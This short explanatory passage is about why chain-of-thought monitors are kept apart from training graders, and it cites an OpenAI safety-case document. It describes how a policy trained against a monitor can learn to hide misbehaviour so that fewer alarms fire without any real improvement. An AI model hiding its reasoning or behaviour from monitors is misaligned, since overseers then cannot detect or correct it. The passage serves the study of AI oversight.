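Keeping the two apart also matters for safety, because training a policy against a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor looks for. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms even if the policy's behaviour had not improved. OpenAI applies this principle to chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes the company's practice of keeping chains of thought from the automated graders used in training. As a result,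 those graders cannot penalise bad reasoning directly, even when it is obvious.
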